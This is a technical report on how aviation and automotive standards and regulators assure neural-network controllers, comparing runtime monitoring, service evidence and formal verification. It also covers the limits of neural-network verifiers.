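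The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It contains general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people, so, like Issue 2, it does not cover aircraft that operate without human involvement. It has no legal force until EASA adopts it. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

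A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. It was still to come in September and appears not to have been published by early December. Until it is in force, aircraft manufacturers have a general set of draft objectives but no rule adapted to aircraft design for how to satisfy them.

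The guidance is further along than the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with a remote human or none. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes several ideas in the draft that bear on monitoring. One is delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring a person would otherwise do. Another is shadow operation, in which a system runs to collect real-world data. A third would allow a system to drop one assurance level if it demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

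Shadow operation would help with perception more than with control. A network that only estimates the aircraft's position can run alongside the pilot, and engineers can score its estimates against the true position. A controller running in shadow has no effect on the flight, so the data would not show whether its small errors build up.

### The industry standard

ED-324, known as ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to fill the gap left by DO-178C. It is being written by a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International that has worked on machine learning since 2019. The first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a meeting scheduled for 7 December.

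The first issue of the draft standard will cover only networks that developers train on examples with known right answers and that stay fixed in service. It stops at level C for aircraft, as EASA's concept paper does, but for air traffic systems it goes one level higher than EASA will initially accept.

EASA and the committee also describe a network's errors differently. EASA wants an estimate of how often the learned component will fail. The committee regards a deployed model as software, so the model is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The committee also equates safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds, so a network that makes few enough errors can still count as correct.

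When a requirement allows some errors, one error found by a monitor doesn't show that the network is defective. Suppose the requirement allows errors on 1% of images and the monitor finds 12 errors in 1,000 independent images. A network that just meets the requirement would make at least 12 errors about 30% of the time. Deciding whether the network is defective therefore takes a statistical test, and the standard's users will have to agree on how much evidence is enough. The account of system safety that SAE International and EUROCAE gave in 2025 relies on controlled development, data quality and measured performance, and does not include runtime monitoring.

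### Controllers learned by trial and error

Many of the learned controllers in research are trained by reinforcement learning, which the first issue of the standard will not cover. The committee plans to include it in a second issue. EUROCAE expects a gap analysis of the method by 30 June 2027, but that will only identify what a standard would need to add. Given how long the first issue has taken, an agreed standard for such controllers is probably years away.

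The difficulty is partly technical. Supervised training uses a fixed set of examples, so an inspector can ask whether the labels are right and whether the examples represent real operation. A controller that learns by trial and error generates its own data, usually in a simulator, and the data change as its behaviour changes. It learns from a reward instead of from correct answers for each situation. The inspector would need to know whether the reward expresses the actual requirement, whether the simulator is realistic, and whether the controller explored dangerous situations often enough to learn from them.

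The taxiing design that Katz and colleagues studied avoids the problem, because its network, trained on labelled images, only estimates position, and a simple formula sets the steering. A developer who needs a controller trained by trial and error could instead use runtime assurance under F3269, but the authority would still have to accept that design for the particular aircraft.

A second network trained to copy the controller's commands would nominally be closer to the first issue's scope, but the commands used as correct answers in its training would come from a controller that nobody had assured. The draft offers no route for a controller that keeps learning in flight.

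### The United States

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets a direction for the agency but does not list the evidence that would be enough for approval. It separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterwards, because authorities can assess a fixed system once per version, while a changing one needs continual assurance. The FAA favours starting with less critical uses and building on experience, and it expects to draw on industry standards.

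ED-324/ARP6983 therefore matters in both the US and Europe, and the committee presented its draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. The FAA and EASA are also coordinating more closely. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that their leaders agreed to hold regular reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation.

### What monitoring evidence can be used for

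| Document | Monitoring evidence | Purpose | What it does not replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Problem records from service | Credit towards particular objectives, if the authority agrees | The remaining objectives |
| DO-333 | None, because it covers sound proofs | Replacing some reviews and tests | Tests on the real computer |
| ASTM F3269 | Evidence that the monitor and recovery function work in time | Containing an untrusted controller | High assurance of the monitor, switch and recovery function |
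| EASA concept paper, EXP-04 to EXP-08 | Checks on inputs, outputs and confidence | Detecting operation outside the approved conditions | Learning assurance within those conditions |
| EASA concept paper, EXP-09, SA-02 and SA-03 | Recorded events and trends | Testing design assumptions in service and investigating accidents | The safety assessment before approval |
| EASA concept paper, SRM-01 and SRM-02 | An output monitor with a traditional backup | Reducing risk left by gaps in explainability and learning assurance | Safety, security and ethics assessments |
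| NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Builds on the concept paper | A general framework | Rules for each area of aviation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | None in the 2025 presentation | Assuring how developers build and test a fixed, supervised network | Assessment of the whole system |
| FAA roadmap | No specific evidence | Setting the agency's direction | Approval requirements |

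## What evidence do car standards and regulators ask for?

Four documents cover different parts of the safety work on a learned driving system. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning, and UL 4600 covers the assurance case that must combine all of this. The first three come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the fourth from the American standards body UL. None of them is a law. Laws on whether a car may go on the road and what its maker must report afterwards vary considerably between countries.

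### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262, whose second edition came out in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a bug in the steering software. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (1 to 4), and for how hard it is for the people involved to prevent that harm (1 to 3). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

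Suppose a lane-keeping controller could steer into oncoming traffic. The hazard has severity 3 because people could die, and exposure 4 because the car is often on roads with oncoming traffic. If an alert driver could usually correct the steering (controllability 2), the hazard is ASIL C. In a driverless car nobody can correct it, so the hazard becomes ASIL D.

As in aviation, the level sets how strictly engineers must develop the software, not how often it may fail. Only random hardware failures have numerical targets, and the target at ASIL D is fewer than one per 100 million hours.

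Engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two elements as B and B, C and A, or D and quality management only, which carries no integrity level. In principle, this suits runtime assurance well, because engineers can assign D to the monitor and recovery function and only quality management to the neural network. The aviation guidelines are stricter, since if one part is level A, the other must be at least level C.

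The split requires the elements to be sufficiently independent, so a monitor that reads the same camera as the controller is a poor candidate. Each element must also satisfy the original requirement by itself. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous steering commands fails this condition, because partial coverage does not count. A geofence check might qualify, but a betting monitor probably would not.

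### Proven in use

Under ISO 26262, if a component has already run for long enough in other cars, its maker can argue that it is "proven in use" and skip some of the development work the standard would otherwise require. The maker has to count observable incidents, which are reported failures that the component caused and that could have violated a safety requirement, even if nobody was hurt.

The required confidence is 70%. If incidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 30% gives

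t = 1.2/λ

An incident doesn't end the attempt, but it roughly doubles the hours.

| Level | Incident rate must be below | Hours with no incident | Hours with one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 1 in 10 million hours | 12 million | 24 million |
| ASIL B or C | 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million | 244 million |
| ASIL D | 1 in a billion hours | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion |

If people drive their cars for 300 hours a year, a million cars reach the ASIL D figure in four years. This is feasible for a brake component in a popular model. But 70% confidence is a weak standard of proof, because a component whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing. At the 95% confidence level used for the 3/n bound, ASIL D would take 3 billion hours.

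The rule is nearly useless for learned controllers. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are about 11 million hours at 25 mph, slightly less than ASIL A requires, and they span many software releases. The credit applies only to a component that has not changed, or whose changes engineers can show to be harmless. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so in practice the count of hours would start again. As with aviation's credit for service history, someone also has to notice the incidents, and a monitor could help with that.

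### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm caused by insufficiencies in the intended function or by misuse that the designers could have foreseen. For example, a camera network that mistakes a strip of fresh tar for a lane marking may be running exactly as its developers built it. ISO 26262 is of little use in that case because no part has failed.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers then try to shrink the hazardous groups. They look for triggering conditions, such as tar strips in low sun, and improve the function or restrict where it may operate. To find hazards they haven't thought of, they rely on varied driving, simulation and, after release, monitoring in the field.

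Here a monitor is used to discover triggering conditions. Suppose that in 100,000 hours of driving it finds 40 kinds, 12 of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen once by the hours driven, so the car should meet a new kind about once every 8,300 hours. If that rate isn't falling, the list of known hazards is far from complete. The estimate applies only to driving like that in the sample, and it leaves out conditions that the monitor doesn't flag as a problem.

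ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the data suit those requirements, analyse how the model could fall short, and build an assurance argument from the results. For the lane network, a requirement might be a position error under 10 cm in 99.9% of images, with separate figures for rain and night.

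ISO/PAS 8800 also covers measures during operation, including monitoring to detect when inputs have drifted from the training data and to collect cases for retraining. This monitoring supports the argument that the model is still suitable, which the developer must make again after each retraining. The specification does not set an error rate that every network must achieve, so the developer has to justify the 99.9%.

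### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is about the assurance case itself, which it calls a safety case. According to UL, the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the standard's core chapters as numbered clauses with detailed prompts, which range from mandatory items to pitfalls to avoid. A company can choose its own argument but has to deal with the prompts.

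The standard uses monitoring mainly for safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity that uses "a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". The measurement supports the claim until it crosses the threshold, at which point the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt. Hard braking per thousand miles, for example, becomes an SPI only when someone sets a limit and states which claim fails if the limit is crossed.

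Take a driverless motorway car with a learned lane-keeping controller. Its safety case claims that lane-keeping errors cause less than one serious crash per 10 million hours, on the strength of two lower claims:

- The car drifts over a lane line unintentionally at most once per 10,000 hours.
- At most one such drift in 1,000 leads to a serious crash.

The indicator for the first claim is the number of unintended crossings per hour of automated driving. Engineers have to define a crossing precisely, for example as a wheel more than 10 cm over the line with no planned lane change. They also have to measure crossings with something other than the lane-keeping network, such as a lidar that locates the car on a detailed map.

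Suppose 100 cars each drive ten hours a day for 30 days, or 30,000 hours in total. A controller that just meets the limit would average three crossings in that time. By chance, it would have four or more, a rate above the limit, in 35% of months. The company therefore decides in advance to declare a breach only at seven crossings, which such a controller would reach in 3.4% of months.

In the next month the cars cross a line eight times. The neighbouring lane is empty each time, and none of the crossings appears in a crash report. Even so, the first claim has failed. The best estimate of the crossing rate is now 2.7 per 10,000 hours, and the estimated rate of serious crashes rises to 2.7 per 10 million hours. The company can find and fix the cause, or keep the cars off the roads where the crossings happened. It could also argue that crossings are less dangerous than it had assumed, but that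 needs new evidence. Raising the threshold without such evidence would make the indicator worthless.

The monthly rule would report a breach in only 39% of months if the true crossing rate were twice the limit. For a controller exactly at the limit, it would also report at least one false breach in about a third of years. A betting test would suit these counts better because it accumulates evidence from month to month.

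The second claim, that fewer than one drift in 1,000 causes a serious crash, is harder to monitor. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 drifts without a serious crash. At one drift per 10,000 hours, that is 30 million hours of driving, the same as it would take to demonstrate the top claim directly. A practical indicator would instead test an assumption behind the second claim, such as how often another vehicle is alongside when the car drifts.

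Some claims can be refuted without statistics. If a safety case states that the car never passes a stopped school bus with its lights flashing, one confirmed event refutes it. Waymo's school-bus failures would have refuted such a claim.

A certificate audit fits this scheme too. The claim is that the certificate's condition holds in the approved operating conditions, the measurement is the monitor's wealth, and the threshold is 1/δ. The safety case must then show what else depends on that claim.

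The company writes the claims and picks the thresholds itself, which weakens the indicators as evidence. It can set a limit so loose that it will never be broken, and a hazard that the safety case leaves out has no indicator. The value of the indicators therefore depends on whether an independent assessor challenges them.

Regulators sometimes use the term more loosely. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, applies it to crashes, near misses and risky behaviour. The paper reports a test of how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. The first score means that a random crash looks more dangerous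 than a random piece of normal driving 88% of the time. Because crashes are rare, most alarms based on these measures could still be false. A learned controller may also crash in situations that human drivers handle easily, with a normal gap to the car in front.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted common requirements for automated driving systems. There are two versions because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of the other agreement, including the United States and China, to write into their own law.

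Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the text at the end of July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules don't define this level of performance with a single number. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, emphasises the safety case as the main instrument. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and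 in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and credible tests, including any simulations. Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and report on it (UN News, 2026). The cars must record safety-relevant data.

Which occurrences must be reported is still under discussion. One category is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", roughly a safe stop, when one is necessary. In an April proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE noted that the text does not require a report under this category if the car stops in an unsafe place. A car stranded in a fast lane might therefore not be counted. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed defining the classes of occurrence by objective, measurable criteria and requiring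 an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, need their own requirements. Its concerns include how to reproduce a failure and find its cause after an accident. A recording of the car's actions helps only partly, because it doesn't show why the network produced them.

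### What the European Union requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or as self-parking cars. An authority must approve the vehicle type before it can be sold. To decide, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety case, audits its safety management and runs physical tests.

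The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, so manufacturers may justify another measure. This target is about 2.7 times stricter than the death rate for human drivers in the US that Kalra and Paddock used, and 100 times looser than the aviation target for catastrophic failures. Demonstrating that vehicles meet it takes 30 million hours without a death, which is five and a half years for 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day.

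That fleet size matters because the EU has limited most driverless types to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the limit, starting with self-parking cars. Among other things, it requires these cars to stay at or below 30 km/h and avoid all collisions with anything in their path. A related EU measure brings self-parking cars into the ordinary approval system, which allows unlimited production.

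Whenever the automated system is active, the vehicle must record 17 kinds of event, including switching on and off, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures, requests to a remote operator and stops to reduce risk. Each record contains the reason where appropriate, the date, the time to within a second, the position and the software version, which lets an analyst separate one release from the next.

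The manufacturer reports on three timescales:

- It must notify the authorities and the Commission without delay of any collision with the system engaged that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold.
- Within a month, it must report problems that it needs to remedy, such as operation outside the operational design domain (ODD) or a failure to reach a safe stop.
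- Every year, it must report rates per hour or kilometre for a longer list, which includes misuse, maintenance problems and newly identified scenarios.

The annual report must show that performance in service is consistent with the manufacturer's pre-approval assessment. This requirement is close to a safety performance indicator, because it compares a prediction with a measurement. But the regulation doesn't set thresholds for how large a discrepancy must be to count as inconsistent.

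A log that meets only the minimum recording rules would not support the indicator in the lane-keeping example. The list of 17 events includes intentional lane crossings but not unintended ones, so if the car drifts over a line and back without an emergency manoeuvre, the mandatory log may not record it. Certificate alarms are not on the list either. Manufacturers have a general duty to collect data on safety-relevant incidents, so they could log both.

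The manufacturer must have a process for correcting problems and updating the vehicles. Its safety management certificate lasts at most three years, and authorities can withdraw it earlier. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, authorities can also order a recall or take the vehicles off the market. The same law lets the European Commission impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Britain

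The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation before a car can legally drive itself. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. If no one on board can take over, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey.

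The Act makes monitoring a duty of the government as well as of companies. Ministers must assess how authorised vehicles perform against the safety principles and publish the results. They can require companies to share information, but the Act leaves it to later regulations to specify what to record and when to report. As of 2025, the government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

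The penalties for a breach are unusually broad. The government can order corrective action, impose fines, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Giving false safety information or withholding it can be a crime, with heavier sentences if someone dies or is seriously injured. Independent inspectors can investigate an incident to find its causes without assigning blame. These rules may encourage companies to keep detailed monitoring records, since disclosing a record of a problem is less risky for them than concealing it.

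### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before sale. Those standards cover things like brakes and airbags, and none sets a required level of driving skill for an automated system. States can add conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

Federal oversight depends mainly on what happens once cars are on the road. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes. The latest amendment took effect in June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarises the conditions. The order applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed,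 or the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report other crashes involving these systems monthly.

NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, and they suit that purpose better than measuring safety. The order does not ask for total miles driven, so the reports alone give the number of crashes but not the crash rate. The order also does not cover violations without a crash or require the car to keep a particular log of its automated driving.

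If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can open an investigation and ultimately order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days. NHTSA can also penalize incomplete reports. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after leaving important details out of its reports on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

The global regulation may change this system, but not automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process for adopting the rules and may give notice that it cannot adopt them. In July, NHTSA also opened a consultation, which runs until July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after deployment.

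### The difference from aviation

Aviation authorities, the EU and Britain all require approval before use, while the US government lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and intervenes when something goes wrong. All of them want evidence from service, but car regulators rely on it more, partly because a large robotaxi fleet can accumulate the 30 million hours behind the EU's indicative target, whereas a new aircraft type cannot realistically accumulate 3 billion. EASA therefore wants service data mainly to check assumptions that an applicant has already defended. The EU's car rules use service data in a similar way but accept a less demanding target at the outset. In the United States, a robotaxi can carry passengers before any federal official has reviewed its safety case, so regulators must rely on crash reports and recalls for much of the protection that approval provides for aircraft.

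## Where does evidence from sampled traces fall short of a formal proof?

Aviation and car authorities both want evidence from service, but no service record, however long, amounts to a proof. The record covers only states that vehicles have been in, and the monitor misses some of what goes wrong even there. A proof also covers states that no vehicle has ever been in, but it relies on a model that may not match the vehicle.

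### All states and visited states

Suppose a taxiing controller steers the wrong way when low sun, a wet surface and worn paint coincide, which happens in one run out of a million. The chance that this combination never occurs in 100,000 runs is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. For a million runs, it is still 37%. Attempting a formal proof with a model that included sun, water and paint would expose the fault before the first run.

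A monitor may also need more than one visit to the faulty region to detect the fault. If the aircraft spends three seconds there, a monitor that takes ten readings per second gets only 30, and most of the median detection delays in the experiments were far longer than that.

Verification programs can find faults that are very hard to find by trying inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a set of 60 tests, some with planted violations that are hard to find with standard search methods. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, found violations in 45 of the tests.

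A proof covers states that sampled traces miss. This matters because engineers seldom know in advance which states a vehicle will reach, and past traces predict them poorly after a change of route, season or software. Henzinger and colleagues make a good argument that much of the effort behind this extra coverage is wasted. As the number of state variables grows, even an infinitely long run visits a negligible share of the possible states, so a verifier mostly checks states that never occur.

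### What alarms and silence prove

A certificate's proof fails if its conditions are violated at even one state, so checking sampled states cannot complete the proof while other states remain unchecked. In a random system, an alarm is not conclusive either, because it may be false.

Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a certificate is valid, and that their monitor raises an alarm in 5% of runs if the certificate is valid and in 50% if it is broken. An alarm raises the probability that the certificate is broken from 1% to 9%, and a run without an alarm lowers it to 0.5%. If each run has an independent 50% chance of exposing a broken certificate, ten runs without an alarm lower the probability that the certificate is broken to about 1 in 60,000.

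Runs without an alarm can be good evidence, but only about faults that those runs had a chance to expose. If the certificate fails only in a region that no run enters, every run looks the same as it would with a valid certificate, so the probability stays at 1% whether there are ten such runs or ten million.

The absence of an alarm does not show that the vehicle is safe at that moment. Cao and colleagues note that a system can move towards an unsafe state without triggering an alarm, as long as its movements are consistent with the certificate. A barrier certificate with a starting value of 0.16 allows up to 16% of runs to become unsafe, and those runs may not violate the certificate.

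### Too fast to detect, or between two readings

A betting monitor needs several readings to detect even the most blatant violation. If no score exceeds 1, its wealth can at most double with each reading, so it takes at least five readings to grow from 1 to an alarm threshold of 20. At ten readings per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m in that time. A proof has no such delay because it is finished before the car moves.

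Monitors can also miss what happens between readings. If a monitor takes a reading every tenth of a second, a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 2 m between readings and can cross a forbidden strip 1 m wide undetected. Engineers can fix this by making the monitor raise an alarm within 1 m of the strip. The alarm zone is then 3 m wide, so the drone would have to fly faster than 30 m/s to cross it between readings. But a trace alone can't establish that the drone is unable to fly that fast. That requires an argument about its engines and aerodynamics.

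In continuous time, the monitor designed by Giacobbe and colleagues can miss violations between two readings because it tests only the expected change in the certificate over the whole interval. Suppose the certificate should never rise on average, but its expected change is +0.2 in the first half of an interval and −0.3 in the second. The total is −0.1, which passes the condition being tested even though the certificate rose on average in the first half.

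### What the sensors cannot see

Suppose two cars approach a queue of traffic at the same speed and distance, but one has just come down a mountain and its brakes are too hot to work properly. Until the drivers brake, both cars produce the same trace, so a monitor that reads only speed and distance must give the same result for both.

A proof can handle an unseen quantity by covering every value it might take, such as every brake temperature up to 600 °C. If the proof succeeds, a car is safe at any temperature in that range. The result is cautious, because even a car with cool brakes must keep the longer distance that hot brakes require. The proof also doesn't cover brakes hotter than 600 °C.

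Violations can also average out when they depend on something the monitor doesn't measure. Suppose a monitor's expected score is +0.02 on wet patches of runway and −0.03 on dry ones, and an aircraft crosses equal numbers of both in an unpredictable order. If the monitor can distinguish wet patches from dry ones, it can bet only on the wet patches and will eventually raise an alarm. Otherwise, its average score is −0.005, so every bet loses on average.

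In the simulated building with weakened heating, favouring scores from similar temperatures solved this problem, but only because temperature was among the monitor's readings.

### Claims about the long run

No finite trace can refute the claim that an aircraft will eventually reach the centreline. Monitoring a certificate only partly solves this problem, because the claim can be true even if the certificate is violated. For example, the robot on the hill reaches its target with probability 1 if its chance of slipping never exceeds one half, even though it doesn't make the steady progress the certificate requires.

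Claims about probabilities are also hard to refute. One unsafe run does not contradict a certificate that guarantees at least an 84% chance of staying safe. Two unsafe runs out of two would be fairly strong evidence against it, since they have at most a 2.6% chance of happening if the guarantee holds and the runs are independent. If a certificate instead guarantees a failure rate of at most one in a billion runs, a single early failure would discredit it, but no practical number of safe runs could confirm it.

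### False alarms across a fleet

If a valid certificate limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per flight, an airline could expect up to 500 false alarms in 10,000 flights. If ten more flights had real violations and the monitor caught them all, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

Dividing the 5% false-alarm probability among all 10,000 flights, as Cao and colleagues suggest, raises the wealth threshold from 20 to 200,000. During a steady violation, detection time is proportional to the logarithm of the threshold, which rises from 3.0 to 12.2, so detection takes about four times as long.

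This may be acceptable for a slow fault, as with the robot, whose monitor would typically need 132 steps instead of 32 at a slip chance of one half. It may not be acceptable for a fast fault, as when the taxiing aircraft stops correcting its course. The monitor then gets about 115 readings before the aircraft reaches the runway's edge, so the wealth would have to grow by 11% per reading instead of 2.6% to raise an alarm by then.

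An airline may not know how many flights there will be. Cao and colleagues mention halving the limit with each run, which keeps the total below 5% however many there are. But the threshold is then 20,480 on the tenth flight and above 10³¹ on the hundredth, so the monitor soon becomes useless. A limit that shrinks with the square of the flight number works better. Its threshold on flight 10,000 is 3.3 billion, which takes only about seven times as long to reach as a threshold of 20.

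For an audit, engineers can instead average the final wealth of all the flights. While the certificate holds, the expected average is at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. If 100 of the 10,000 flights share a fault and each ends with a wealth of 2,000, the average reaches 20, even though no single flight came close to 200,000. But engineers can compute this average only after the flights end, which is too late to protect those 100. A correct proof needs no adjustment for the number of flights because it covers every flight.

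### What verifiers can prove today

These are strong arguments for proof wherever engineers can obtain one, and verification programs have improved greatly. A standard test uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the encounter. Early attempts to check ten properties of these networks took between seconds and days per check, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 checks with a time limit of under two minutes per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found violations in the other 47.

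*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The competition has also grown since then, to eleven teams in 2026. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the 2026 tests most relevant to control and cameras.

| Test | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
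| Safety certificates for systems with 2 to 6 state variables | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor drone | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with an image generator | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Object recognition after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition with altered pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The certificate tests are the most relevant here because they require the conditions to hold throughout a bounded state space. Verifiers can check this for small systems. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the problem supplies the equations of motion, which the verifier takes as given.

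The quadrotor test replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, to make the problem easier for verifiers. The 68 proofs therefore apply only to a drone that moves as the network predicts. To extend them to a real drone, somebody would have to bound the difference between the network's predictions and the drone's actual motion.

Most of the competition's tests concern a network's output at one instant. Proving that a vehicle stays safe over time is harder, because each command affects the next input and small uncertainties can build up. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for such closed-loop problems, in which four programs worked on 12 test systems.

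One of these systems is an adaptive cruise control that uses a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each. The car in front starts braking at 2 m/s², and the programs must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The car behind starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the car in front at 32 to 32.2 m/s. A proof would therefore cover one manoeuvre, at one braking strength, within a narrow range of starting speeds. It would not cover emergency braking at 8 m/s² or anything that happens after the five seconds.

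According to Sasaki and colleagues, verification still cannot handle the very large networks in many real applications. Another obstacle is that a proof may cover only narrow properties. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but those properties concerned small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. Whether a vehicle is safe is a much broader question.

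### Describing what a camera will see

Engineers can write down the range of distances and speeds a network might receive, but not the range of pictures, so the competition's tests use three substitutes.

The simplest way to define the inputs for a formal proof is to take one photograph and allow every pixel to change a little. In the traffic-sign test, no verification program proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found violations of 36. The violations are real weaknesses of those networks, but rain and shadows don't change pixels in this random-looking way.

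A proof can also cover small camera movements. One test uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel can change when the camera moves by 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 such properties. However, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s moves 0.01 mm in two microseconds, so covering a whole runway this way would take an enormous number of proofs.

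The remaining option is an image generator like the one Katz and colleagues trained for the taxiing aircraft, which reduces the input to four numbers. This makes the mathematics easy enough that nine programs settled all 60 properties in this test, which concern whether the controller's commands stay close to a simple linear formula. But no verifier can determine whether the generator can produce everything a real camera would see.

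### When the proof itself is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 hidden violations, then checked whether verifiers would wrongly declare the networks correct. It found bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished prototype gave 955 of these answers, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Other errors may have gone unnoticed. In a test of image classifiers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT had given ten faulty answers elsewhere, and a false proof would have been hard to spot in this test because its designers had removed most cases with known violations. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate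 program can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can affect the result. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that verifiers that ignore rounding can approve networks that violate the property being checked, and it gives inputs that cause such violations.

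Later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they still prove facts about an ideal network with exact arithmetic, whereas the vehicle's computer runs a rounded version. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a network that recognises 98% of handwritten digits at 64-bit precision and 0.1% at 32-bit precision. All eight verifiers they tested missed this kind of hidden behaviour when it appeared only at a precision the verifier did not use.

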